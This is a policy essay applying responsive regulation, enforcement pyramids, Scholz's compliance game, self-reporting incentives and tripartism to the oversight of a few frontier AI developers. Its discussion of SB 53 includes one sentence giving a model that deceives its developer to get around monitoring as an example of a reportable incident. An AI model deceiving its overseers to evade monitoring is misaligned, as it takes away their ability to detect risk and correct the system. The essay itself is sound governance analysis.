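# Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramids for a small number of AI developers

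## What responsive regulation is and what it would ask of AI developers

Responsive regulation is an approach to enforcing the law in which an agency matches its severity to a firm's conduct. The agency begins with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the firm does not cooperate, and eases off once it does. The name comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. The book draws on fieldwork in coal mining, drug manufacturing and nursing homes. Ireland and the United Kingdom have since written versions of the idea into law. People have begun only more recently to ask whether it would suit frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

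Suppose an agency suspects that one of these companies has published an incomplete safety report. Something close to this came up in August 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems and kept a fuller version private. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate in the private version was only slightly short of a doubling, and that the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models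 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR cannot fine anyone, but an agency in its place would have to choose between talking to the company, sending it a formal warning and punishing it. From the outside, the agency would struggle to tell whether the public wording was an honest summary of an uncertain number or the company had skewed the number on purpose. A fine would give an honest company a reason to write less down next time, but a friendly conversation would show a dishonest one that skewing numbers has no consequences.

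### Deterrence, compliance and mixed motives

Scholars had argued over this choice for years before 1992. In 1980 the sociologist Albert Reiss named the two sides the deterrence model, in which companies obey the law only when they face tough sanctions, and the compliance model, in which gentle persuasion is enough to get most of them to obey. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that most regulators held the second view and most academics the first. The academics thought the regulators had come to side with industry, while the regulators thought the academics had no idea how to get results.

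Ayres and Braithwaite replied that the useful question is when to punish and when to persuade. Punishing first is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that does it will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. It also insults managers who believed they were acting responsibly, and some of them stop trying. Firms start to hunt for loopholes, and the state writes ever narrower rules to close them. Persuasion alone fails because some firms will exploit it. So the regulator should cooperate first, get tough with a firm that cheats, and forgive it when it reforms. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat, and they recommend it even when they assume that firms care only about money.

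Braithwaite's fieldwork gave him reasons to doubt that assumption. While interviewing executives and following inspectors on their rounds, he met managers who cared only about profit, others who cared only about patients, and many who set a minimum for one and then pursued the other. The same person could also shift between motives. Over three days, one nursing home administrator showed him a caring self, a dictatorial self and an economically rational self. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite cases where good conduct brought no obvious reward, in reply to economists who might dismiss the caring talk as humbug. A drug company kept fairly high standards in a country with effectively no drug regulation, and nursing homes agreed to costly changes in places where the authorities never prosecute.

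This is evidence that both motives exist, but the authors concede that it does not show how common each one is. For that they borrow an estimate from Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. Those shares describe a whole economy, and 5 percent of nine AI developers is less than half a company, so an agency would have to judge each developer on its own record.

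People within a firm also want different things. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and show them the relevant files. Inspectors were much more likely to hear such things if they came as friendly persuaders than if they acted like policemen. Safety researchers inside an AI company might help regulators in the same way.

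Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and this bears on AI more than their other arguments for persuasion. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reason similarly about frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, and adding more detailed rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are still new, and regulators have limited expertise and access to information. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. This makes relying on persuasion difficult, because the lack of knowledge that leads a regulator to use persuasion also makes it hard to tell whether persuasion has worked.

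### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known part of the theory is the enforcement pyramid, a ladder of responses to a single firm. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a short paper from 1990, gave an example with these rungs, from the base up:

1. Persuasion. Officials explain what the law requires and try to win the firm's agreement. Most enforcement activity happens here.
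2. A warning letter, which puts the complaint on record.
3. A civil penalty: a fine without a criminal conviction.
4. A criminal penalty, after a prosecution.
5. Suspension of the firm's licence, or a temporary shutdown of the plant.
6. Revocation of the licence, which ends the business.

The agency moves up a level only when the one below has failed. Scott stresses in *The regulatory state and beyond* that it also moves back down when the firm complies. For the developer with the incomplete report, the first three levels could be a meeting, a letter naming what is missing, and a fine. Braithwaite's claim concerns the pyramid's shape, and he expected the levels to differ between industries.

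Regulators need many levels of penalty because an agency that can only take a television station off the air will hardly ever do so. The public would not accept that penalty for an ordinary breach, and the stations know this. Scott calls a structure with a large gap above the warning level a "broken pyramid", which is arguably worse than having no formal sanctions. Graded penalties also discourage delay. A firm that expects to bargain can save money by holding out, unless doing so brings heavier fines and more frequent inspections. The top levels are for firms that are too stubborn or too badly run for fines to change them. Revoking their licences takes them out of the market.

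Ayres and Braithwaite also propose that the more severe the sanction at the peak of the pyramid is, the more of its business an agency can settle by talking. In earlier research on 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a cluster with enormous powers that they never or hardly ever used. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies benign big guns. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a bank, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station, though commentators described the Tribunal's actual method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

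That is a hypothesis, because the Australian data recorded how agencies behaved but were inadequate for measuring whether those agencies achieved their goals. The reputation is also easy to damage. In 1987 the Tribunal's own chairman said that defects in its legislation made it "a toothless tiger". A firm determined to litigate can also expose a bluff in court, and frontier developers can afford the lawyers to do so.

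Scott reports a separate complaint from lawyers, that two firms can commit the same breach and receive different treatment, and that wide discretion makes the reasons hard to see. He thinks agencies can address both points by publishing their enforcement policies and practices. This would matter more with a few AI developers than with thousands of nursing homes, because close rivals would soon notice if the regulator fined one of them for something that had led only to a phone call for another.

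### The second pyramid and enforced self-regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for a whole industry, with layers that are strategies of regulation. The base is self-regulation. The next layer is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own safety rules and the state approves and enforces them. The third is command regulation, in which the state writes the rules and officials decide case by case whether to punish a breach. The peak is command regulation with automatic punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this last step to an army burning the bridges behind it, because officials visibly give up the option of relenting. Each step up gives the state more control but also adds rigidity and conflict. Because one company's misconduct can lead to stricter regulation of all of them, firms have a reason to discourage misconduct by the others.

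AI developers started at the base of the pyramid, with voluntary safety frameworks in which a company says how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first of these to September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and METR counts twelve that have done so.

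The case for the next layer up is that insiders can detect wrongdoing more easily than government inspectors can. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a medical director at a drug company who suspected a scientist of running 10 safety trials and inventing the results of the other 90. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used. A government inspector could hardly have done so without arousing suspicion. But even if a company is better able to police itself, it may not be willing to, particularly when compliance costs money.

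Enforced self-regulation tries to use firms' ability to regulate themselves and make them willing to do so. The state compels each firm to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and public-interest groups can comment. The firm sets up an independent inspection unit, which government inspectors audit. If management overrules the unit, the firm's compliance director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. These rules can be simpler than general ones because they cover one company, and the company can revise them quickly when the technology changes.

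A developer's safety framework starts to look like this once a law makes it binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does so for large frontier developers, defined by annual revenue above $500 million and training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework, and they risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. These requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

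SB 53 lacks several parts of the 1992 design, though. No agency approves a developer's framework, and the developer may change it at will if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. The statute also creates no licence that the state could suspend or revoke.

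The lack of approval seems the most serious gap, because a company with a vaguer framework has less to breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine leading developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. It also finds that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides.

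### What developers report, and why an agency depends on it

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. The five American-owned companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published safety frameworks. The Institute urged each of the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France) to publish a full one.

A framework is a company's promise about its future conduct, while the other reports describe what has already happened. When a company releases a new model, it publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what it found. Risk reports cover more, including the dangers of models that a company uses internally; Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. California requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three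 months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One example of a critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. An environmental inspector can sample the river below a factory without the owner's help, but no outsider can independently examine a model that the company has not released, or a test that it ran and did not report. Even an invited evaluator depends on the company for permission to publish evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most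 informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praised the company for revealing alarming things that it could have kept to itself, on the condition that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing it requires someone who is in a position to notice them.

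An agency therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies, since they control much of what it learns. But friendly terms can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that policies which allow cooperation to grow between an agency and an industry may allow capture to grow too. Braithwaite has since written more bluntly on his website that without some third party in the game, money will capture and corrupt regulation. An agency that oversees thousands of nursing homes can fall out with one of them without losing much information, but an agency with a few AI developers would deal with the same people year after year, and a quarrel with one could cut off much of its information about the most advanced models. The central question is whether those repeated dealings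 would produce honest safety reporting or a regulator that serves the firms.

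## Theory: when repeated dealings make cooperation and honest reporting pay

A firm that cares only about money may still deal honestly with a regulator it expects to meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite took this argument from the political scientist John Scholz, who worked out how much the firm has to care about those later meetings. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, began with two air-pollution cases he had investigated in California. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the scrubber (an exhaust-cleaning device) that the rules required. The change cut emissions more than a scrubber would have, and the firm spent less. In another district, a firm fought the agency over a similar rule, then eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

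### Scholz's game

Scholz gave rough figures for those two outcomes and made up figures for the other two, in which one side takes advantage of the other. The firm wants to keep its yearly costs down, and the agency wants to remove as much pollution as possible.

| | Agency is lenient | Agency is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2m; 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4m; 125 tons removed |
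| **Firm cheats** | Firm pays $1m; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3m; 75 tons removed |

The firm pays the $4m if it develops a cleaner process in good faith and the agency then insists on the scrubber as well.

If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1m by cheating whether the agency is lenient or harsh. The agency removes 25 more tons by being harsh, whatever the firm does. So the firm cheats and the agency is harsh, which puts them in the bottom right corner, with $3m and 75 tons, although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

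Repetition helps because the agency can base its next move on the firm's last one. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat, which here means starting out lenient and then being harsh only in a round that follows cheating. Let δ, the discount parameter, be the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to the next round relative to this one. A cost of $2m next round then counts as 2δ today, and the same cost a round later counts as 2δ². In millions of dollars:

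1. A firm that always complies pays 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ).
2. A firm that always cheats pays 1 in the first round and 3 in every later round, which adds up to 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ).
3. Complying costs no more than cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≤ 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≤ 1 + 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

A firm might instead alternate, cheating in one round and complying in the next to regain the agency's leniency. It would pay $1m and then $4m, while a firm that always complies pays $2m each round. Steady compliance costs no more than alternating when 2 + 2δ ≤ 1 + 4δ, so δ must again be at least 0.5. Scholz relied on a proof by another political scientist, Robert Axelrod, that if neither constant cheating nor alternating beats steady compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. The same threshold applies to a firm that has already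 cheated, which can either pay $4m once to regain leniency and $2m a round afterwards, or keep cheating and pay $3m a round. With these payoffs, the agency also needs a δ above 0.5, or it will do better by exploiting firms that comply.

Tit-for-tat owes much of its reputation to computer tournaments that Axelrod (1984) described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Game theorists submitted programs, which played each other in matches of about 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat did consistently well, although Scholz warns that it is not the best strategy in every situation. An agency that plays it loses only one round to a firm that always cheats, and quickly resumes cooperating with a firm that reforms. The strategy is also simple enough for a firm to recognise, which matters because the firm has to know that cheating will bring retaliation.

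### How much the future counts

Scholz's δ combines the interest rate, r, with the firm's estimate of the chance of another round, q, so that δ = q/(1 + r). Scholz put the cost of capital for an average industrial company, the return its investors demand, at up to 20 percent. At 20 percent, δ is 0.83 if another round is certain. (Scholz subtracts the 20 percent from 1 instead and gets 0.8.) Both figures are well above 0.5. But if the firm thinks the chance of another round is below 60 percent, δ drops below 0.5 and the firm does better by cheating.

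Cooperation also depends on the length of a round, which Scholz treats as the time the agency needs to find out what the firm did. If that takes two years instead of one, his δ of 0.8 falls to 0.64. If it takes four, δ falls to 0.41 and the firm cheats.

This is why a small number of firms and regular contact should help. Scholz reports that each inspector had to cover 1,515 sites at the American workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for going by the book, and 63 at California's milk and dairy division, which had a reputation for cooperation. In the study of 96 Australian agencies from which Ayres and Braithwaite drew the benign big guns, agencies were less likely to rely on prosecution if they oversaw few companies in a single industry and sent the same inspectors back to them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that capture would produce the same pattern. An agency with nine AI developers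 to watch could know each of them far better than a dairy inspector knows a farm. But Scholz notes that a well-organised industry facing a single-industry agency can bargain as a bloc, with all the firms offering to comply at a lower standard than the agency would get from them one by one.

A frontier developer could still have a low δ. Scholz observes that firms close to bankruptcy care little about future rewards. A developer that expects its next model to settle who leads the industry might likewise care little about how the agency treats it afterwards. A developer might also expect a new government to abolish the agency or take away its powers. In Scholz's model, a firm that foresees such a change stops cooperating some time before it happens. Outsiders can't easily tell how many developers think like this, and one that expects decades of business under a stable regulator would have strong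 reason to comply.

A decisive product also raises the reward for cheating, and tit-for-tat is poor at deterring cheating when the reward is large. Suppose that cheating a lenient agency saves the firm more than $1m. The firm can cheat once, accept one harsh round and be forgiven. The harsh round costs it $2m more than a lenient one would have, so cheating pays whenever it saves more than 2δ million. With a δ of 0.8 that is $1.6m, and even a perfectly patient firm would cheat to save more than $2m. At the same δ of 0.8, an agency that never forgave could deter cheating that saved up to $4m, since the firm would lose $1m in every later round. But as Scholz points out, a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. Neither approach would stop a developer that expected a few months' lead to be worth billions, unless the penalties were also much larger.

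### What graded sanctions add

Larger penalties are easy to write into the rules, but a firm discounts any penalty by the chance that the agency will impose it. Suppose that losing its licence would cost a developer $10 billion, and that the developer sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it over one incomplete safety report. The expected loss is then $1m. A $20m fine that the agency would impose half the time carries an expected loss of $10m. This is why the pyramid has middle levels, and they matter even more if a government considers a developer too important to shut down.

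A law may also lack penalties severe enough for the worst offences. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a law whose only two penalties suit moderately serious offences. A firm bold enough to commit the worst offence may gain more from it than it would lose from either penalty.

Punishing a firm also takes agency time and money, which weakens the agency's threats. Ayres and Braithwaite describe one remedy, in which the firm helps with its own punishment in return for ending it sooner. The American securities regulator persuaded companies such as E. F. Hutton and Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who investigated the companies' misconduct and published their findings. An agency with a small staff could ask the same of an AI developer whose safety report was found to have gaps.

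Scholz's model suggests a further reason for grading. In a second example, a made-up workplace safety case, a firm needs a δ of 0.67 before cooperation pays. Scholz then adds penalties of $1,000, reduced by $150 for firms that comply and by $450 under lenient inspection, because lenient inspectors find fewer violations. The threshold drops to 0.24. With the same reductions, changing the $1,000 would not move the threshold. The threshold depends on how much better the agency treats a firm that cooperates, so a harsher maximum penalty helps only if it widens that difference.

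The difference can also shrink by accident. If the agency in this example gets better at finding faults in firms that mostly comply, but no better at finding them in firms that cheat, the threshold rises from 0.67 to as much as 0.92. Part of the reward for cooperating is that inspectors leave the firm alone. A developer that publishes long, frank risk reports gives officials more to object to than one that publishes short, vague ones, and it will probably notice if every disclosure leads to new demands.

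Braithwaite later set limits on the idea of the benign big gun. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), he considers research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent civil resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a nonviolent movement did worse when it had a violent wing. If a harsher peak always helped, the option of taking up arms should have strengthened these movements. Braithwaite concludes that the evidence refutes the big gun as a general theory of how people influence each other, although he still holds that a tough peak pushes most regulation down towards dialogue. His limits concern violence, and taking away a company's licence is not violence, so they do not show that the idea fails for AI developers. They do mean that regulators cannot assume that adding a harsher sanction will make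 the milder ones work better.

### Harrington's two groups

In the 1980s, American environmental inspectors rarely visited firms and seldom fined them, yet most firms seemed to comply. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in 1988 to explain this. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) lays out the model in general form. The agency sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group, and inspects the strict group more often and fines it more heavily. If inspectors catch a lenient-group firm breaking the rules, they move it to the strict group. A firm gets out of the strict group by passing an inspection.

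The numbers in this example are invented. In the lenient group, the agency inspects a firm in 20 percent of rounds and moves violators to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, it inspects a firm in 50 percent of rounds and fines violators $10m. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient group. Let δ be 0.8.

- In the strict group, a firm that cheats expects a fine of $5m a round. If it went on cheating for ever it would never leave, and the total, discounted to the present, would be $25m.
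- In the lenient group, a firm that always cheats expects the same fines, but only after inspectors catch it. Its discounted total is about $11.1m.
- Getting out of the strict group is therefore worth about $13.9m. Complying gives the firm a 50 percent chance of getting out by the next round, and that chance is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × $13.9m, or about $5.6m.
- Adding the $5m fine that it avoids, the firm will comply in the strict group as long as this costs less than about $10.6m a round.

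The agency gets more than twice the compliance effort that the expected fine would produce by itself. But once the firm is back in the lenient group, it cheats again. With these numbers it spends an average of five rounds there for every two in the strict group, so it complies only about 29 percent of the time. Friesen shows that if the agency wants full compliance, sorting firms gives it no advantage. A firm that always complies bears the same costs in both groups, so being moved to the strict group is no punishment. The fine in the lenient group would have to deter cheating on its own. Partial compliance may be acceptable for a pollutant that does harm in proportion to its quantity, but it is much less acceptable for a rule against releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

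The result also depends on strong assumptions. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that it may not hold when firms differ and the agency does not know their compliance costs, which is surely the case with AI developers. *Regulatory Dealing* explains the same puzzle differently: an agency may tolerate some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. In a laboratory test by Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, people responded less sharply than the model predicts. The basic mechanism still carries over to a small group of developers. An agency with small fines can offer a way out of close supervision, and a firm may spend a good deal on compliance to get it.

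### When a developer would report its own breach

The argument so far has assumed that the agency eventually finds out for itself what firms have done. An agency overseeing AI developers would depend heavily on what they choose to tell it. In 1994, the law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging a firm that reports its own breach about as much as it could have expected to pay, on average, if it had kept quiet. The firm then loses nothing by reporting, and breaking the rule is no more attractive than before.

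Let q now be the chance that the agency discovers a breach that the firm has hidden. Let F be the fine after discovery, and L the value of the trust that the firm loses when the agency learns it hid something. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay q × (F + L). If D is the penalty after disclosure, the firm discloses when

D ≤ q × (F + L).

Suppose a developer finds that one of its safety tests was faulty and that a published result is wrong. It thinks the agency has a 20 percent chance of finding out, in which case it would be fined $50m and lose trust worth $100m. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $150m, or $30m, so the developer will report the fault if the penalty for reporting is $30m or less. If it had no trust to lose, it would report only if that penalty were $10m or less.

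The value of the lost trust depends on the developer's future dealings with the agency. Suppose that good relations save the developer $25m a year, through fewer inspections and quicker answers, and that the agency would end them for good if it caught the developer hiding something. At a δ of 0.8, all the later years together are worth four times one year, which gives the $100m. At a δ of 0.5 they are worth only $25m, and the ceiling falls to $15m. A developer therefore needs a more lenient offer before it will confess if it doubts it will be dealing with the same agency in a few years, or if it expects the agency to forgive it quickly. The second case is a problem for tit-for-tat, which forgives quickly.

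D must include everything that disclosure costs the developer, such as bad press, a delayed release or a suspicious official. California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1m per violation, so with the same 20 percent chance and $100m of lost trust, the ceiling is $20.2m, and the fine accounts for only $0.2m of that. If disclosure costs the developer more than about $20m in reputation and delay, it will keep quiet even if the state waives the fine.

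Penalty discounts for companies that report themselves can also be too generous. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct* that such discounts can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. In the example above, suppose that breaking the rule earns the developer $20m. The developer obeys if the expected cost of a breach is $30m. But if the agency cuts the penalty for self-reporting to $10m, the developer can break the rule, report itself and keep $10m. To prevent both the breach and the cover-up, the penalty for disclosure has to be between $20m and $30m. The agency would have trouble finding that range because it doesn't know how much the developer would gain from the breach or how likely the developer thinks it is to be caught.

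### Misread signals and breaches no one can detect

Scholz's basic game assumes that each side learns what the other did by the end of the round. Suppose instead that both play tit-for-tat and the agency once mistakes compliance for cheating. The agency is harsh in the next round, while the firm is still complying. The firm retaliates by cheating in the round after that, but by then the agency has seen it comply and turned lenient again. They can keep alternating like this indefinitely. The firm's average cost rises from $2m to $2.5m a round, and the agency removes 87.5 tons on average instead of 100. A second mistake could leave the firm cheating and the agency harsh at the same time.

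Mistakes of this kind seem likely with AI developers, as the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggest. An agency could wait for a second bad sign before it retaliates, but then every developer would know it could get away with one. The enforcement pyramid probably handles such mistakes better than plain tit-for-tat. Its first steps are a conversation and a letter, which do little harm to an innocent firm and let it explain before anyone fines it. This works only if the explanation can change the official's mind, so the official needs some way to check it.

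Breaches that nobody can detect are a harder problem. Scholz accepts that if the agency never learns what the firm did, the firm has every incentive to cheat, however much it cares about the future. Likewise, under the reporting condition, the ceiling is zero when q is zero, whatever the size of the fine. A small q may also be too low. If disclosure costs the developer $10m in bad press and discovery would cost it $150m, disclosure pays only if the developer believes the agency has at least a 6.7 percent chance of finding out. Below that, even waiving the fine would not make disclosure pay. The agency would have to raise q, for example by protecting whistleblowers or putting its own testers inside the company, or rely on managers who would tell the truth anyway.

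Repeated dealings also don't protect against a breach that does all its damage at once. Scholz sees it as a strength of tit-for-tat that a determined cheat can exploit the agency only in the first round. With air pollution, the agency misses the chance to remove 50 tons in that round and can be harsher the following year. If a developer conceals a dangerous fault and the model then causes a catastrophe, harsher enforcement afterwards will not undo it.

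## Theory: how the same dealings lead to capture, and what outside groups can do about it

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the repeated contact that makes cooperation worthwhile also creates a danger of capture and outright corruption. An official who expects to deal with the same firm every year can take a bribe every year, and the firm can keep buying lower standards. Neither has to risk much at the start, because they can begin with small favours and move on to larger ones once they know the other side returns favours and keeps quiet. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with police corruption, which is most common in the squads that deal with prostitution, gambling and drugs, where officers meet the same lawbreakers repeatedly, and less common among officers who deal with burglars.

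The power to punish adds to the danger, because an official who never punishes anyone has no leniency to sell. An enforcement pyramid deliberately combines close relations with industry and regular punishment. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, corruption seemed more likely where an agency had both, although Ayres and Braithwaite call the data highly speculative.

Most of the favours exchanged between officials and AI developers would probably be legal. An official might overlook a late report, and the developer might brief the official early about its next model. Honest cooperation would involve much the same exchanges, so an outsider who saw them would struggle to tell cooperation from capture.

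### Why the usual remedies weaken cooperation

Agencies usually guard against corruption by rotating the staff who deal with each firm. This makes favours harder to arrange, but it also makes good behaviour less rewarding. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its supervisor will still be in the job next year, and that a successor would ignore its record. With a 20 percent cost of capital, its discount factor δ falls from 0.83 to 0.42. In Scholz's pollution game, a firm needs a δ of at least 0.5 to do better by complying. Good records would help by showing a new supervisor how the developer had behaved, but the agency would still lose much of what the old supervisor had learned about the developer's systems.

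An agency can also give its officials less discretion, since they cannot sell an exemption they have no power to grant. But strict rules would have prevented the cleaner outcome in Scholz's first Californian case, and they leave an agency with no leniency to offer a firm that does more than the minimum. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore leave officials with wide discretion and have someone outside the agency watch how they use it.

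### How much capture it takes

To work out what the outsider has to prevent, Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the agency cares about. Let α be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a firm has won the agency over. The agency then acts as if its payoff were

α × (the firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the agency's own payoff).

At 0 the agency cares only about its public task, and at 1 it cares only about the firm's profits.

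Scholz's game measures the firm's payoffs in dollars and the agency's in tons of pollution, so adding them requires a common unit. If we assume that removing 25 tons is worth $1m to the public, and score the firm at 6 minus its costs in millions of dollars, each side's possible payoffs are 5, 4, 3 and 2.

| What happens | Firm's payoff | Agency's own payoff | Agency's payoff after capture |
|---|---|---|---|
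| Firm complies, agency is lenient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firm complies, agency is harsh | 2 | 5 | 5 − 3α |
| Firm cheats, agency is lenient | 5 | 2 | 2 + 3α |
| Firm cheats, agency is harsh | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the firm cheats, the agency gets 3 from being harsh and 2 + 3α from being lenient. When the firm complies, the agency gets 5 − 3α from being harsh and 4 from being lenient. In both cases the agency gets more from being lenient once α is above one third, so above that value it is lenient whatever the firm does. The firm then gets 4 by complying or 5 by cheating, so it cheats. Caring about future rounds no longer deters it, because the agency won't be harsh in those rounds either.

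The one-third threshold depends on the dollar value officials put on the harm. If they value the harm from 25 tons at $4m, the firm has to push α above two thirds before they stop punishing it. If they value it at only $0.5m, one fifth is enough. A developer could therefore get lenient treatment by persuading officials that the risks from its models are small, without making them care any more about its profits. Since experts disagree about those risks, officials might accept that argument in good faith.

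Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three forms of capture by where the two sides start and where they end up:

- Inefficient capture starts with a firm that complies and an agency that is lenient. It ends with the firm cheating and the agency letting it. The firm gains 1 and the public loses 2.
- "Zero-sum" capture starts with a firm that cheats and an agency that is harsh. The firm goes on cheating and the agency becomes lenient. The firm gains 2 and the public loses 1.
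- Efficient capture also starts with cheating and harshness, but it ends with the firm complying and the agency being lenient. Both sides gain 1.

"Zero-sum" is an imprecise name, since the total rises in this example and would fall if 25 tons were worth more than $2m. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the total to fall in many real cases. They also object that this form of capture gives cheats an advantage over honest firms and harms the people who breathe the pollution.

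Capture can be efficient when an agency cares a little about a firm's costs, because the agency will then stop demanding a scrubber from a firm that has already cleaned up. This works only if the agency stops wanting to be harsh with firms that comply before it stops being willing to punish firms that cheat. With Scholz's figures, both happen at the same value of α. If harsh treatment cost a complying firm an extra $3m rather than $2m, the agency would leave complying firms alone once α passed one quarter and would keep punishing cheats until α reached one third. Between those values, a firm that expects the agency to respond to its behaviour will comply.

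In the model, the firm can lobby past one third if doing so is cheap enough. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want agencies to train officials to think it unreasonable to hound a cooperative firm and disgraceful to let a cheating firm go unpunished.

### Tripartism

Their main safeguard is tripartism, which makes an outside public-interest group a third player. The group gets three rights:

1. It and all its members can see all the information that the regulator has.
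2. It has a seat at the table when the firm and the agency negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the agency.

Workplace safety is the simplest example. A safety representative elected by the workers tours the site with the inspector, attends the closing meeting and receives the report. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running, the representative can take the company to court. Most Australian states had moved toward this system by 1992, and Victoria had 14,000 such representatives and 200 government inspectors.

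The third right does most to deter capture. Any one group can sue a firm that has won over the agency, so the firm has to win over every group as well. If there are N independent groups and each costs as much to capture as the agency, the total cost is N + 1 times that of capturing the agency alone. In Scholz's game, a firm with a δ of 0.8 gains $1m a round from inefficient capture, or $5m in all. If winning over the agency costs $3m, the firm will pay it. Adding one outside group raises the cost to $6m, and the firm is better off complying.

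This arithmetic is less comforting for AI. If leniency over one release were worth $1bn to a developer, and each group cost $3m to win over, it would take 333 groups to make capture unprofitable. Ayres and Braithwaite mostly discuss a version with a single group, which would only double the cost of capture. But they also point out that some people can't be bought, and that no sensible company would try to bribe the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. One incorruptible group can waste everything a firm has spent on the others, so the choice of groups matters more than their number.

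### Objections to outside groups

An outside group can also be captured, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue that its leaders would always have rivals. Members who learn of a bad deal can vote the leaders out or leave and start a new group, and other groups can compete for the seat. Most members need not pay attention, as long as a few read the reports and object publicly. This protection is weaker if the groups all depend on the same few funders, because a firm that won over the funders could influence every group.

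Someone also has to decide which groups take part. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument, mentions a proposal to give every citizen vouchers to assign to groups, so that the state could favour the groups that collected the most. The groups can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite would accept car rental firms as monitors of car safety, since those firms want reliable cars. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and many others, and that such groups, as well as the AI industry, would try to sway a central regulator. A professional body that takes part in regulation might use safety law to keep AI from competing with its members.

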